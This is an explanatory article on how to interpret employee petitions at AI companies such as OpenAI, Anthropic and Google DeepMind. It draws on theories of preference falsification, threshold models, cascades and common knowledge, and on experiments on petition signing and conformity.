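# What employee petitions at AI labs reveal about staff beliefs on safety

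## What a staff petition is and what a signature could mean

A staff petition is a written statement, nearly always containing a request, that employees of one or more companies sign together and address to someone who could act on it, such as a chief executive, a board of directors, a government, or sometimes the public. The press more often calls it an open letter. Unlike a vote, a petition gives people no way to register opposition, so a missing name may belong to an opponent, a supporter who kept quiet, or someone who never read it. Signing is also usually visible to other people, unlike marking a ballot.

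Staff at the companies that build AI have signed several petitions since 2023, and many readers take the number of signatures as a gauge of what insiders think about safety, though they disagree on what it shows. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government for tools that could slow AI development, had more than 1,100 employee signatures by the end of the day it appeared. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* took the list as unmistakable evidence that many lab employees are "terrified" of how fast things will go. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, wrote of the same signatories, "It is their company. They could just stop." The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* classed that objection as bad faith.

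### The companies and their boards

Three companies account for most of the signatures. OpenAI makes ChatGPT. Platformer, in *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*, traced OpenAI's change from an obscure non-profit, founded out of fear that AI could threaten humanity's existence, into a business that prioritized speed. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, makes the Gemini models. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a GitHub user's copy of the public list of signers made on 28 July 2026, counts 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta, the owner of Facebook.

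A chief executive runs such a company from day to day, but the board of directors can appoint and dismiss the chief executive. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, on a Friday in November 2023. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* reported that by the end of Monday, 747 of 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the three directors still holding out resigned and brought Altman back.

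OpenAI also has bodies with narrower responsibilities. Three safety researchers it dismissed in the autumn of 2026 sent their protest to its Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council because, as Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, those bodies oversee safety there. Google DeepMind is part of Google, so its staff tend to write to Google's leaders. Bloomberg's *Google Staff Urge Pichai to Refuse Classified Military AI Work* (2026) described one such letter, from hundreds of AI researchers to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai.

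### How a petition gets its signatures

People who do not work at the company may write a staff petition. A group of current and former employees published Right to Warn, a 2024 letter on whistleblowing, as Burga (2024) reported in *Employees Say OpenAI and Google DeepMind Are Hiding Dangers from the Public*. Two non-profits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, organised *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. The employer may also help write the text. Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's language, as Axios reported in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A few days later, Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) credited OpenAI researchers instead. The difference matters because a text that management helped write is safer to sign than one that staff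 wrote without its knowledge.

Drafters face a trade-off between how much a petition commits its signers to and how many people will sign it. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown, used the word "pacing" rather than "pause", and left the worst dangers unnamed, so that people could sign without endorsing any one view of the risk. Mowshowitz admired this approach, but it means an outsider learns less from each signature. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked with many of the signers, told Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, that "they don't want a pause", but other signers plainly do.

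Organisers also decide who may sign. Right to Warn accepted former employees as well as current ones. AECJ's *AI Open Letter*, a petition from an employee group at Amazon, lists more than 1,000 Amazon employees separately from more than 4,000 outside "solidarity signers". *Pacing the Frontier* was for employees of frontier AI companies, which build the most capable models, but the organisers applied this rule loosely. The list that akrolsmir copied includes the chief scientists, but also a consultant to Anthropic, a researcher at the open research group EleutherAI, several recruiters, account executives who sell to customers, and a content producer at Meta, so headlines about "AI researchers" do not describe all the signers.

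The signing rate also depends on eligibility, because it is the number of signatures divided by the number of people who could have signed. For the OpenAI letter of 2023, the rate was 97% (747 of 770). There is no official count of eligible signers for *Pacing the Frontier*. Andrew Trask, whose figures Mowshowitz reproduced, used headcounts from LinkedIn to estimate that about 3% of OpenAI's staff had signed by the evening of publication.

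Engadget's *Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter in 'solidarity' with Anthropic* reported that all the signers of We Will Not Be Divided, a February 2026 letter about military uses of AI, were verified current employees, and that its organisers worked for neither Google nor OpenAI. An organiser can check employment by, for instance, asking for a message from a work address, but whoever does the checking will usually learn the signer's name. An anonymous signature therefore hides the name from the public and the employer, but often not from the organisers, so an employee who wants to sign in secret has to trust them.

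The organisers control what everyone else sees. An OpenAI employee known online as roon said he signed *Pacing the Frontier* with his real name, but the organisers thought his pseudonym was cooler. They also chose the order of the names. The petition's page shows twenty before the reader has to click for more, starting with the chief scientists of Thinking Machines (a younger AI company) and OpenAI, followed by a co-founder of Anthropic.

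The list stayed open after publication. It had 1,134 signatures on 28 July and 1,293 on the morning of 30 July, and the programmer Simon Willison quoted 1,324 a few days later. People who signed while the text was circulating privately knew only what colleagues or organisers told them about the other signatories, whereas anyone signing on 30 July could first read more than a thousand entries.

| Letter | Date | Main demand | Signatures | Anonymity |
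|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI staff letter | November 2023 | The remaining directors resign and reinstate Altman | 747 of 770 employees | None reported |
| Right to Warn | June 2024 | AI companies stop barring criticism over risk and do not retaliate against staff who raise concerns | 13 current and former employees | 6 of 13 anonymous |
| We Will Not Be Divided | February 2026 | Google and OpenAI refuse to let the Pentagon use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight | Over 450 at first report, almost 400 of them from Google | About half anonymous |
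| *Pacing the Frontier* | July 2026 | The US government supports an international effort to build tools for pacing automated AI development | 1,324 by early August | 267 of the first 1,134 anonymous |

The figures for Right to Warn come from The Hill. The New York Post (2024) counted eleven current or former OpenAI employees among the thirteen signers.

### Three beliefs that pass for one

Staff beliefs "about safety" include how dangerous a person thinks AI is, whether they trust their employer to handle it, and which policy they want. Commentators tend to treat these as one belief, but a person can hold any of them without the others. For example, an engineer may think AI could kill everyone, trust Anthropic more than any rival to prevent it, and oppose government involvement altogether.

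People who sign the same petition can disagree about the danger, and a count of signatures does not show the difference. The 70 public comments that akrolsmir copied with the names are good evidence of this, because everyone who wrote one had signed the same few sentences. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic does not think the present pace is dangerous yet, and signed to have the option of slowing down later. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, also of Anthropic, called building things smarter than humans without knowing how to control them "an insane and suicidal thing to do".

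Few of the comments touch on trust in the employer. The petition doesn't raise it either, since its drafters blamed the competitive pressure that every company and country faces. Swante Scholz of Google did bring it up, worrying that "my company" was feeding a race that makes catastrophe more likely. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, by contrast, began by quoting his employer's stated position and strongly agreeing with it.

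Signers differ even more on policy. Francesca Surraco of Anthropic wants binding regulation now. Micah Carroll of OpenAI wrote that an internationally coordinated slowdown, or even an indefinite ban on development, might soon be urgent. Danny Sawyer of Google expects pacing to be extremely difficult and possibly harmful, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI hoped that the government's tools would not be "expansive or excessive".

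The other three letters differ in how much they show about these beliefs. The 2023 OpenAI letter was about who should run the company. Its signers accused the directors of undermining the company's mission by the way they dismissed Altman, and someone could agree whether they thought AI was very dangerous or not dangerous at all. Right to Warn comes closest to a statement about trust, since its signers complained that confidentiality agreements let them raise concerns only with the companies that might be ignoring those concerns. We Will Not Be Divided was about two uses of AI. Its signers urged their leaders to *continue* refusing the Pentagon, so someone who fully trusted those leaders could sign it to strengthen their position. Adding the four signature counts, or drawing a trend line through them, would mix answers to different questions.

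### Five reasons to sign

The obvious reason to sign a petition is that the person has read it and agrees with it. Max Kaufmann of Anthropic wrote that he was "personally quite scared of the pace of progress", so there is little reason to look for another motive in his case.

Employees may also sign because they fear disapproval or retaliation. Over the weekend before he signed the OpenAI letter, Ilya Sutskever, a director and the company's chief scientist, came under increasing pressure from staff to change sides, according to people cited by The Irish Times. Fear can also discourage signing, depending on management's position. An Anthropic employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* joined the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Anthropic endorsed the text. A Google employee who signed the letter to Pichai was urging him to turn down work that Google was then negotiating for. The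 economist Timur Kuran uses the term "preference falsification" for publicly expressing a view that differs from one's private view because of social pressure.

Staff may also copy other signatories without being pressured. A recruiter who sees the names of three chief scientists may reason that the scientists know more about automated research than recruiters do, and sign for that reason. This is sensible, but the signature then repeats the scientists' judgement rather than adding the recruiter's own.

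Signers can have a financial motive when a letter's outcome affects what they earn or own. Microsoft had promised to hire any OpenAI employee who followed Altman, and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce offered to match OpenAI researchers' salaries, so threatening to quit was less risky than it looked. Employees who hold shares in their company also lose money if it falls apart. Critics suspect a commercial motive behind *Pacing the Frontier* too, saying the leading companies want rules that keep smaller rivals out. The Next Web called this "a charge, not a proven motive".

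The last reason is tactical: people sign because of the effect their signature will have on others. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need for coordination. Common knowledge is something that everyone knows, that everyone knows everyone knows, and so on. Jeff Klingner of Google made the same argument, saying that coordination becomes possible once people in the various labs, in China and in the US, can see that the others also want to slow down. Tactics can also lead people to sign something milder than they believe. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future, but he signed a request for only the tools for one because a show of broad agreement seemed a valuable step.

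As Clyde's comment shows, an employee may sign for several of these reasons at once. They may half believe the text, notice that their whole team has signed, and think the petition won't harm the company.

### Why a believer might not sign

Fear is the first explanation to consider when employees who agree with a petition don't sign it. Korbak and colleagues wrote that their dismissal had made former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that had been ordinary at OpenAI until the week before. Confidentiality agreements can also keep employees from speaking. The signers of Right to Warn said that theirs kept them from voicing concerns outside their companies, as South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections* reported. Agreeing with a letter but not signing it is self-censorship. Some people who do this are waiting for the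 number or share of signers to reach their own threshold.

Other employees who are alarmed about AI don't sign because they disagree with the text, not because they are censoring themselves. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, went through *Pacing the Frontier* clause by clause and found that it softened the danger almost throughout. Soares does not work at a lab, but an employee with the same opinion could well refuse to sign for that reason. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI, deeply wary of how any government might use such powerful technology, signed with what he called "a bit of a conflicted endorsement", and others with the same doubts probably decided not to sign.

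An employee may also not have signed for more mundane reasons. The organisers may never have reached them. Mowshowitz thought the effort behind *Pacing the Frontier* had concentrated on senior staff, which would leave many junior employees off the list whatever their views. Some people dislike petitions, or expect to get more done by talking to their manager.

### What a count leaves open

A private belief is what a person would say about a question if nobody could ever link the answer to them. What leaders, boards and outsiders want from a petition is the share of all staff who privately hold the view in the text. Call that share A, and let r be the signing rate, s the share of signers who privately agree, and n the share of non-signers who privately agree. Then

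A = r × s + (1 − r) × n

The number of signatures gives only r, the share of staff who signed. In the 2023 OpenAI letter, r was 0.97. The 23 people who did not sign could change A, the share of all staff who hold the belief, by at most three percentage points, so A depends almost entirely on s, the share of the 747 signers who meant it. For *Pacing the Frontier* at OpenAI, r was about 0.03 on Trask's figures. Whether all of those signers were sincere or none were would change A by only about three points, so A depends almost entirely on n, the share of the other 97% who hold the belief. Interpreting a letter therefore requires estimating s and n, and checking whether the estimates change when the belief is about the danger of AI, the employer or policy.

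## Theories of why people sign what they do not believe

Signing a letter is a yes-or-no choice, which an employee usually makes after some colleagues have chosen and knowing that others will see the answer. People face the same kind of choice in riots, revolutions and fashions, and most of the theory that helps with petitions comes from scholars trying to explain one of those. They offer several reasons why s, the share of signers who privately agree, may be well below 100%, and n, the share of non-signers who agree, may be high at the same company.

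### Kuran's account of public stances

In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), Kuran distinguished a person's private preference from the public preference they express to others. Three kinds of utility shape the public preference. Intrinsic utility is the value of the outcome the stance might help bring about. Reputational utility comes from other people's approval or punishment of the stance. Expressive utility is the satisfaction of saying what one thinks, which a person loses by saying something else. An employee deciding whether to sign a petition therefore considers whether it would work, how colleagues and managers would react, and how signing would feel.

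The intrinsic payoff, which a person gets from the outcome itself, often matters less than one might expect. *Sparks and prairie fires* (Kuran, 1989) leaves it out of a formal model of revolutions because a single person has so little influence on the outcome that they treat it as given, however much they care about it. This describes an engineer who would be the 900th to sign a petition fairly well. It describes a chief scientist or director less well, because their signature alone can change what a company does.

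The rest of the model is short enough to write down. Let x, a number from 0 to 1, measure how far an employee privately agrees with a letter, which Kuran defines as the position the person would take in a secret ballot. Let S be the share of colleagues the employee expects to sign. The employee signs if

F(S) + N(x) > f(1 − S) + N(1 − x)

F is the reputational reward for signing and f is the reward for staying off the list, and each grows with the number of people on that side. N is the reward for integrity, which grows as the public stance gets closer to the private one. Kuran does not specify the exact functions. In the simplest case, where each function equals the number inside its brackets, the condition reduces to S + x > 1. An employee at x = 0.3, who would vote against the letter in secret, falsifies their preference by signing once they expect more than 70% of colleagues to sign.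 An employee at x = 0.8, who would vote for it, self-censors by staying off the list as long as they expect fewer than 20% to sign.

Kuran's theory also explains how opinion can look unanimous and then flip. If everyone expects nobody to sign, staff at x = 0.8 keep quiet, which confirms the expectation and makes the staff look content. If a small event then persuades a few people that a fifth of their colleagues might sign, the people at 0.8 sign, which raises expectations further and leads the people at 0.7 to sign too. As evidence for such flips, Kuran cited how badly well-placed observers had foreseen three revolutions. In September 1977, sixteen months before the Shah of Iran fell, a CIA study judged his position very secure. Early in 1917, Lenin told a Swiss audience that men of his age would not live to see the revolution in Russia. In an interview with the political scientist Yascha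 Mounk, Kuran added that people dislike falsifying their preferences, which helps explain why they stop so quickly when they can.

Kuran argued that the people who privately preferred the Shah most would stay with him longest, because taking a false stance would have been hardest for them. He pointed out that some supporters stuck by the Shah at great risk even after his fall. In a rival theory by the economist Gordon Tullock, people gain nothing from integrity, so they change sides as soon as doing so is better for their reputation. If Kuran is right and a petition spreads by pressure, later signers should be less sincere than earlier ones. Asking signers afterwards may not reveal this. *Ronald Reagan tells a joke about buying a car*, a blog post summarising Kuran's 1991 article on the revolutions in Eastern Europe, noted that late joiners go on to portray themselves as long-standing members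 of the opposition.

One difference from Kuran's model of revolutions weakens the pressure to sign a petition. His model puts everyone publicly on one side or the other, but a name missing from a petition need not mean opposition. Abstaining becomes conspicuous only when nearly everyone has signed. Only 23 people were missing from the OpenAI letter of 2023, so colleagues who could see the names could work out who had not signed.

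### Thresholds

In the simple version of Kuran's rule, an employee's threshold is 1 − x, so the less they agree, the more colleagues they need to join them. The sociologist Mark Granovetter had earlier defined a threshold, in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), as the point at which the perceived benefits of joining in exceed the perceived costs. He left open where people's thresholds come from and asked what a group with a given set of them would do.

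Granovetter's main example is a crowd of 100 people in a square. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join, and the thresholds run from 0 to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which sets off the person with threshold 1. Those two set off the person with threshold 2, and the riot grows until all 100 have joined. If someone with threshold 2 replaces the person with threshold 1, the riot ends with one rioter because nobody will join just one other person. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51.

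Granovetter imagined two nearly identical crowds, one in which a hundred people riot and one in which a single person does. He suggested that newspapers would describe the first as radicals and the second as "solid citizens" watching a demented troublemaker. He concluded that it is "hazardous to infer individual dispositions from aggregate outcomes". Likewise, a petition could get a hundred signatures at one company and only one at another with nearly identical staff.

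Granovetter found similar jumps in more natural crowds. He gave 100 people thresholds that followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he raised the standard deviation to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose gradually to six, and just past that point it jumped to nearly 100. He also supposed that crowds of 100 gather at random from a city where every threshold from 0% to 99% is equally common. By chance, 37% of such crowds have nobody willing to start, and another 14% have one starter and nobody who needs only one companion. At most one person therefore riots in just over half the crowds, even though the city's mix of thresholds stays the same. A lab might likewise produce a long list of signatures in March and a short one in June with no change in anyone's opinion.

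Friends' decisions can also influence people more than strangers' do. Suppose 48 people in a crowd of 100 have joined, and one person will join only if the share is at least 50%. If everyone counted equally, this person would stay out. But if they know 20 people in the crowd, 15 of whom have joined, and a friend counts twice as much as a stranger, the share they perceive is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and they join. Similarly, an employee whose whole team has signed a petition may sign it even when the company's overall signing rate is still low.

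Granovetter's thresholds, the share of others who must act before a person joins in, describe behaviour and not belief. He illustrated the difference with the sociologist David Matza's interviews with delinquent boys. Most of the boys did not think stealing was right or particularly want to do it, but they would have lost status by refusing after the others had joined in. Similarly, an employee who signs a petition only after 80% of colleagues have signed could be an opponent who gave in or a supporter who was afraid to sign earlier. In Granovetter's example of a crowd where one person riots and 99 do not, all 99 may have wanted to riot.

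Organisers can get around gaps between people's thresholds by collecting names privately and publishing the letter with a few hundred already on it. Everyone whose threshold is below that number can then sign at once, even if nobody would have been willing to sign second. A large first-day count therefore reflects the organisers' skill as well as the mood of the staff.

### Information cascades

In Kuran's theory, employees know what they believe and decide whether to reveal it. People who are unsure may instead use their colleagues' signatures to decide what to believe. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) shows how this can lead them to the wrong conclusion even when everybody reasons well and nobody cares about approval.

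Their model can be applied to a letter whose claim is equally likely to be right or wrong. Employees decide one at a time whether to sign. Each has a private clue that is correct two times in three, and can see whether earlier colleagues signed but not what clues they had.

Ana decides first and has only her clue, so she signs if it favours the letter. Ben can work out Ana's clue from what she did. If his own clue agrees with hers, he does the same. If it conflicts, he has one clue on each side and tosses a coin. Chloe decides third. If Ana and Ben both signed, Ana's clue was certainly favourable and Ben's probably was, so even if Chloe's own clue is unfavourable, the odds that the letter is right are still 5 to 4, and she signs. The fourth employee learns nothing new from her signature, because she would have signed whatever her clue. That employee is therefore in the same position as Chloe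 and also signs, as does everyone after, in what is called an information cascade. If Ana and Ben had both declined, everyone after them would decline. If they had split, their choices would cancel out and Chloe would decide as though she were first.

If the letter is right, Ana and Ben both sign with probability 2/3 × (2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2) = 5/9 and both decline with probability 1/3 × (1/3 + 2/3 × 1/2) = 2/9. In the remaining 2/9 of cases they split and the process restarts. Two in seven cascades therefore end in the wrong answer.

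The cascade is barely more reliable than asking one person, who would be wrong one time in three, because it leaves nearly all the staff's combined information unused. If 101 employees instead wrote down their own clues in a secret ballot before seeing anyone's choice, the majority would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

Signers in an information cascade do believe what they sign. They would give the same answer in an untraceable survey, so s is close to 100%. The later signatures are still very weak evidence that the letter is right, because they repeat the judgement of Ana and Ben. A board can rely on such a list to learn whether staff are worried, but should count it as only a handful of opinions on whether they are right to be.

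The order in which people sign matters a great deal. Bikhchandani and his co-authors found that if the best-informed person chooses first, everyone else follows immediately and the group acts on one person's information. They noted that it might be better for the best-informed people to choose last, though they could not see how such an order would arise on its own. Petition organisers like to do the opposite and start with chief scientists.

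The information cascade model fits petitions imperfectly, because it assumes that employees see who declined as well as who signed, and a petition shows only the signatures. A list of 300 names might come from a group of 310 people or 5,000, and a reader who doesn't know which can easily overestimate the support. Many lab employees also know a lot about AI themselves, which makes them harder to sway. People are more likely to copy others on questions outside their work, such as a recruiter's view of automated research or a researcher's view of what Washington could competently regulate. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2024), a review of thirty years of research on the subject, found that watching other people doesn't always lead to a cascade and can also pool information efficiently.

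Information cascades break easily because they rest on few clues. In the 1992 model, public news that is weaker evidence than one employee's private clue can end a cascade, however many people have joined. A possible real case is a New Mexico village where 84 growers could switch to a hybrid corn that yielded three times as much as their old seed. The share using it rose from zero to 60% between 1945 and 1947. Two years later it had fallen to 3%, because the villagers had decided that the hybrid tasted worse.

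### Reputational cascades

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, which is about public scares over pollution and food, Kuran and Sunstein (1999) distinguish two kinds of cascade. In an information cascade, a poorly informed person asks, "What is the dominant view within my society?", and adopts the answer as their own belief. In a reputational cascade, a person asks what others will think of them if they don't endorse that view, and endorses it to win approval, whether or not they believe it.

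Their example begins with a waste spill. Journalists and politicians who hope to benefit denounce the company responsible. The first people to notice join in to look virtuous, which makes the criticism louder. More people then notice and join, until the campaign has reached everyone who cares enough about their reputation. This gradual spread depends on people differing in how closely they follow events and how much they mind being unpopular, because otherwise they would all join at once.

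Kuran and Sunstein compare approval to a subsidy and disapproval to a tax, and point out that some people can exert more pressure than others. A high official exerts more than a clerk, and five people who insist on something intensely may exert more than fifty who are mildly concerned. When a senior manager signs a petition, some subordinates may take the signature as evidence that the text is right, and others as a reason to be careful about abstaining. Some people sign only to avoid having to explain why they didn't. Others take the safe position before anyone has pressed them, in case pressure comes later, which Kuran and Sunstein call reputational insurance.

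Pressure can also discourage people from signing. If a letter criticises the employer, the people with the most power to penalise signers usually oppose it, and a reputational cascade may consist of employees falling silent one after another. More employees who agree with the letter then leave it unsigned, and the few signatures look unusually sincere.

Kuran and Sunstein thought that pure cases of either cascade were rare and that the two usually reinforce each other. They also described how a false stance can become sincere. As fewer people voice doubts, the remaining sceptics hear fewer arguments for their own side and begin to wonder what they have missed. Eventually people who once hid their doubts lose them. An employee who signs under pressure in November may therefore sincerely agree by the following summer, so a survey taken then would not show what they thought when they signed.

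### Pluralistic ignorance and common knowledge

When enough people keep quiet, most members of a group can hold a view while wrongly thinking that most others do not. Social psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. *Rational Ritual* (Chwe, 2001) cites a 1972 survey in which 15% of white Americans favoured racial segregation, while 72% believed that most white people in their area favoured it. Granovetter pointed out that pluralistic ignorance can also stall a group whose members are ready to act. If nobody can see what the others have done, many thresholds may already have been passed without anyone knowing.

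Chwe's book is about how groups get out of this state. It deals with coordination problems, in which each person wants to act only if others do too. Telling everyone the same thing is not enough to solve them. Chwe imagined two co-workers on a packed bus when a friend on the pavement shouts to them to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If one hears the shout but isn't sure that the other did, he stays on. He also stays on if he sees that she heard but doubts that she knows he did. Eye contact at the moment of the shout would solve the problem by making the invitation common knowledge.

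Staff who read a petition's public list of signatories learn what their colleagues think, and also know that those colleagues have read the same list. John Schulman signed *Pacing the Frontier* to create this kind of shared knowledge. Unless management publishes the results, an employer's confidential survey is more like a blind-copied email, whose recipients can't see who else received it.

Governments have often understood the difference between a grievance people notice privately and one they know others share. In 1977 the Egyptian president, Anwar el-Sadat, tried to raise the price of bread, which had been constant for decades, and riots followed. Later the government made the loaves smaller and quietly mixed in cheaper corn flour. Chwe's point was that each buyer could notice the change without knowing how many others had noticed. Employers who handle complaints in separate private meetings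 benefit in the same way, whether or not they intend to.

A petition can therefore lead people to reveal beliefs they were hiding or to profess beliefs they do not hold. Chwe observed that public events can do either with the same crowd. Public executions, for example, were meant to display the state's power, but spectators sometimes revolted and freed the condemned. If a list at a lab grows from three names to seven hundred over a weekend, staff may have stopped pretending to be content or started pretending to be outraged, and the growth curve could be the same in both cases.

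Chwe also distinguished coordination problems from free-rider problems, in which each person would rather leave the work to others no matter how many join in. Petitions involve both to some degree. Someone who agrees with a petition and has no fear of signing may still not sign because it already has a thousand names and they think one more would add nothing.

### Whether the theory can be wrong

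The main objection to this theory is that private preferences are hard to observe, so an analyst can fit it to any outcome afterwards. If nearly everyone signs, the explanation is pressure to sign, and if hardly anyone does, it is pressure not to. Kuran himself remarked that after a revolution almost any imaginative writer can construct an explanation to suit almost any social theory, a criticism of other people's theories that also applies to his own. His account implies that nobody can reliably foresee a flip, so failing to predict one doesn't count against it. Cascade models also tend to become popular after the event, as they did in the debate about the Arab Spring uprisings, which Slee (2012) joined as a critic with *What Cascade Theories Don't Tell Us*.

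Taking signatures at face value involves an assumption about private views. Kuran, in *Private and Public Preferences* (online 2008), examined the economists' principle that people's actions reveal their preferences. Someone who joins a riot against the government reveals that they would rather riot than not, but this doesn't show that they want a change of government. Similarly, a signature shows that an employee preferred signing to not signing, all things considered. Inferring anything more requires evidence of what the employee considered.

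Researchers can infer private preferences by comparing what people do in public with what they do when nobody can trace it. Kuran and Sunstein cited a study in which white students were gentler about essays they believed black students had written. The difference disappeared, and sometimes reversed, when the groups could not communicate with each other. Experimenters have since made similar comparisons with petitions and public statements.

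Thresholds can also be tested. Granovetter reported work by David Dozier on the spread of family planning in 23 Korean villages. Dozier used the order in which women in 18 villages had adopted it to estimate how thresholds depended on their circumstances, then predicted the outcome in the other five. When his estimates explained more than half of the variation in thresholds, the predictions were far better than those of standard methods, and when they explained less, the predictions were worse. Granovetter urged caution because some of the data on the women's circumstances could not have predated the period studied. He also said his model would be uninteresting for a group in which nearly everyone has a threshold of 0% or 100%, because hardly anyone's choice would depend on other people's.

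The objection is a good one against anyone who infers a cascade from the number of signatures alone. It is much weaker if the analyst says beforehand what each explanation implies and then tests those implications.

### What to check

The most useful check on why people signed is a secret vote, held before or after the letter circulates. If signers believe the text, the result is much the same at either time. If they sign for the sake of their reputation, the vote shows less support than the list at either time. If they copy colleagues they think are better informed, a vote beforehand shows less support than the list, but a vote afterwards matches it.

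Anonymous signatures are harder to interpret because their meaning depends on whether the pressure comes from management or from colleagues. People who believe in a letter want anonymity when management dislikes it. People who sign to please their colleagues gain nothing from signing anonymously, unless a colleague is collecting the names. In an information cascade, people sign because they trust the judgment of earlier signers. They have no particular reason to hide their own names, but they have little reason to follow an anonymous signer, who could be a chief scientist or a salesperson.

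What signers do later is evidence of their beliefs mainly when it matches the letter. Resigning or refusing a project is much harder than signing a letter, so an employee who does neither may still have believed everything in it.

Reputational and information cascades also differ in how easily they break. Bikhchandani and his co-authors argued that conformity based on punishment usually becomes harder to break as more people conform, while an information cascade is no stronger after a thousand followers than after two. Kuran's account of revolutions is an exception, because a slight shock can bring down a reputational consensus if enough people are close to their thresholds. The table is based on the assumption that any pressure favours signing.

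| | Signers believe the text | Reputational cascade | Information cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing order | People sign when they hear of the letter, and the most worried come early regardless of who else has signed | Believers and people with little to lose come first, signing speeds up as the list grows or managers join, and the most reluctant come last | Signing jumps after a few names that colleagues regard as expert, and further names make little difference |
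| Anonymous signatures | Common if management dislikes the letter, otherwise rare | Rare, because they earn no approval | Followers have no need of them, and anonymous names attract few followers |
| Later conduct | Signers hold to the view in private, and some act on it at a cost to themselves | Signers drop the subject when nobody is watching, unless they have talked themselves into it | Signers act on the view until they learn more, and cite other signers as their reason |
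| Fragility | Support changes with evidence about the subject | Support withstands contrary evidence but can collapse when people discover how many others were pretending | A small piece of credible news can reverse it, however long the list |

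## Experiments on signing and speaking in public

Employees who sign a petition have often seen who else signed, and they know that others will see their own name. Researchers cannot separate these two influences using the list of names alone, but they can in experiments that randomly vary who sees earlier signatures and whose answers other people will learn. Psychologists first did this with petitions in the 1950s, and economists now make similar comparisons in online surveys. Most of these experiments find that other people influence what participants do, but the size of the effect varies widely, and in one experiment people did the opposite of what they expected others to do.

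### Seeing who has already signed

*Social Forces in Petition-Signing* (Blake, Mouton and Hain, 1956) and *Petition-Signing as Adjustment to Situational and Personal Factors* (Helson, Blake and Mouton, 1958) both describe experiments in which passers-by watched the experimenters' secret accomplice sign or refuse to sign a petition just before being asked to sign it themselves. People signed more readily after watching somebody sign. In a laboratory version, *Racial Attitudes and the Action of Negro- and White-Background Figures as Factors* (1963), students watched another student sign or refuse before their own turn. That student was Black for half of them and white for the other half. The students' attitudes to race did not seem to matter much, and in general the situation outweighed personal factors.

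*Group Size Effects on Conformity* (Stang, 1976) came closer to reproducing a list of signatures than experiments in which one person sets an example. Thirty-three student experimenters showed 300 college students petitions that already had zero, four, eight or twelve signatures. Students were more likely to sign a petition with four names than an empty one, but eight or twelve names made no further difference. In Granovetter's terms, few of them can have had thresholds between five and twelve. If thresholds had been spread evenly over that range, as in his imaginary crowd, signing would have kept rising.

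Online petitions can display far larger numbers. In *Social Information and Political Participation on the Internet* (2011), Helen Margetts and colleagues let people sign petitions and donate to causes online. They told some of them how many others had taken part and told a control group nothing. The information had the strongest effect when the number was over a million. This result may have a different explanation from Stang's, because people who see four names on a sheet may conclude that signing is normal, while people who see a million may think the petition could succeed. A few hundred names at an AI lab fall between the ranges the two experiments tested, and employees there probably care more about which colleagues signed than about the total.

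A survey from the 1968 US presidential election shows that observers can badly misread a petition that people sign readily. George Wallace, the segregationist former governor of Alabama, ran as a third-party candidate and needed signatures to get on the ballot in most states. He collected them so easily that many national news media inferred broad popular enthusiasm. Wilcox and Weinberg (1971) doubted this in *Petition-Signing in the 1968 Election*, partly because they took petition studies from the 1950s as evidence that people can sign without being particularly committed to a petition's purpose. In October 1968 they mailed questionnaires to 500 people in a western city who had signed for Wallace. Of the 200 who replied, more intended to vote for Richard Nixon than for Wallace.

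Some signers might have given up on Wallace because they thought he could no longer win, since 73.5% of them expected Nixon to be president. Wilcox and Weinberg therefore also asked who would have made the best president, regardless of how the race had narrowed, and Wallace did little better. The signers liked him more than other registered voters did. Among signers who had not put him first, 36.1% named him as their second choice, compared with 23.2% of registered voters. But they had only signed to put his name on the ballot, and someone can want a candidate to be allowed to run without wanting him to win. Part of the journalists' mistake was to treat the signatures as evidence that the signers wanted Wallace to win.

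### Agreeing with a group aloud

The best-known experiments on conformity measure the pressure of a unanimous group more cleanly than any petition can. Asch (1955), in *Opinions and Social Pressure*, had groups of seven to nine young men say aloud, in turn, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one in each group were working for him. On 12 of the 18 rounds, they all gave the same wrong answer before the real subject spoke. People who do this task without pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 students Asch tested gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time on those rounds. About a quarter never did so, and a few did so nearly every time.

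Asch interviewed the students afterwards. Some of those who yielded had quickly concluded that the others were right. Others went along so as "not to spoil your results", or because they took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves that they had to hide. Only the first group said what they believed. All who yielded underestimated how often they had done so, which is a reason to be cautious about signers' later accounts of why they signed.

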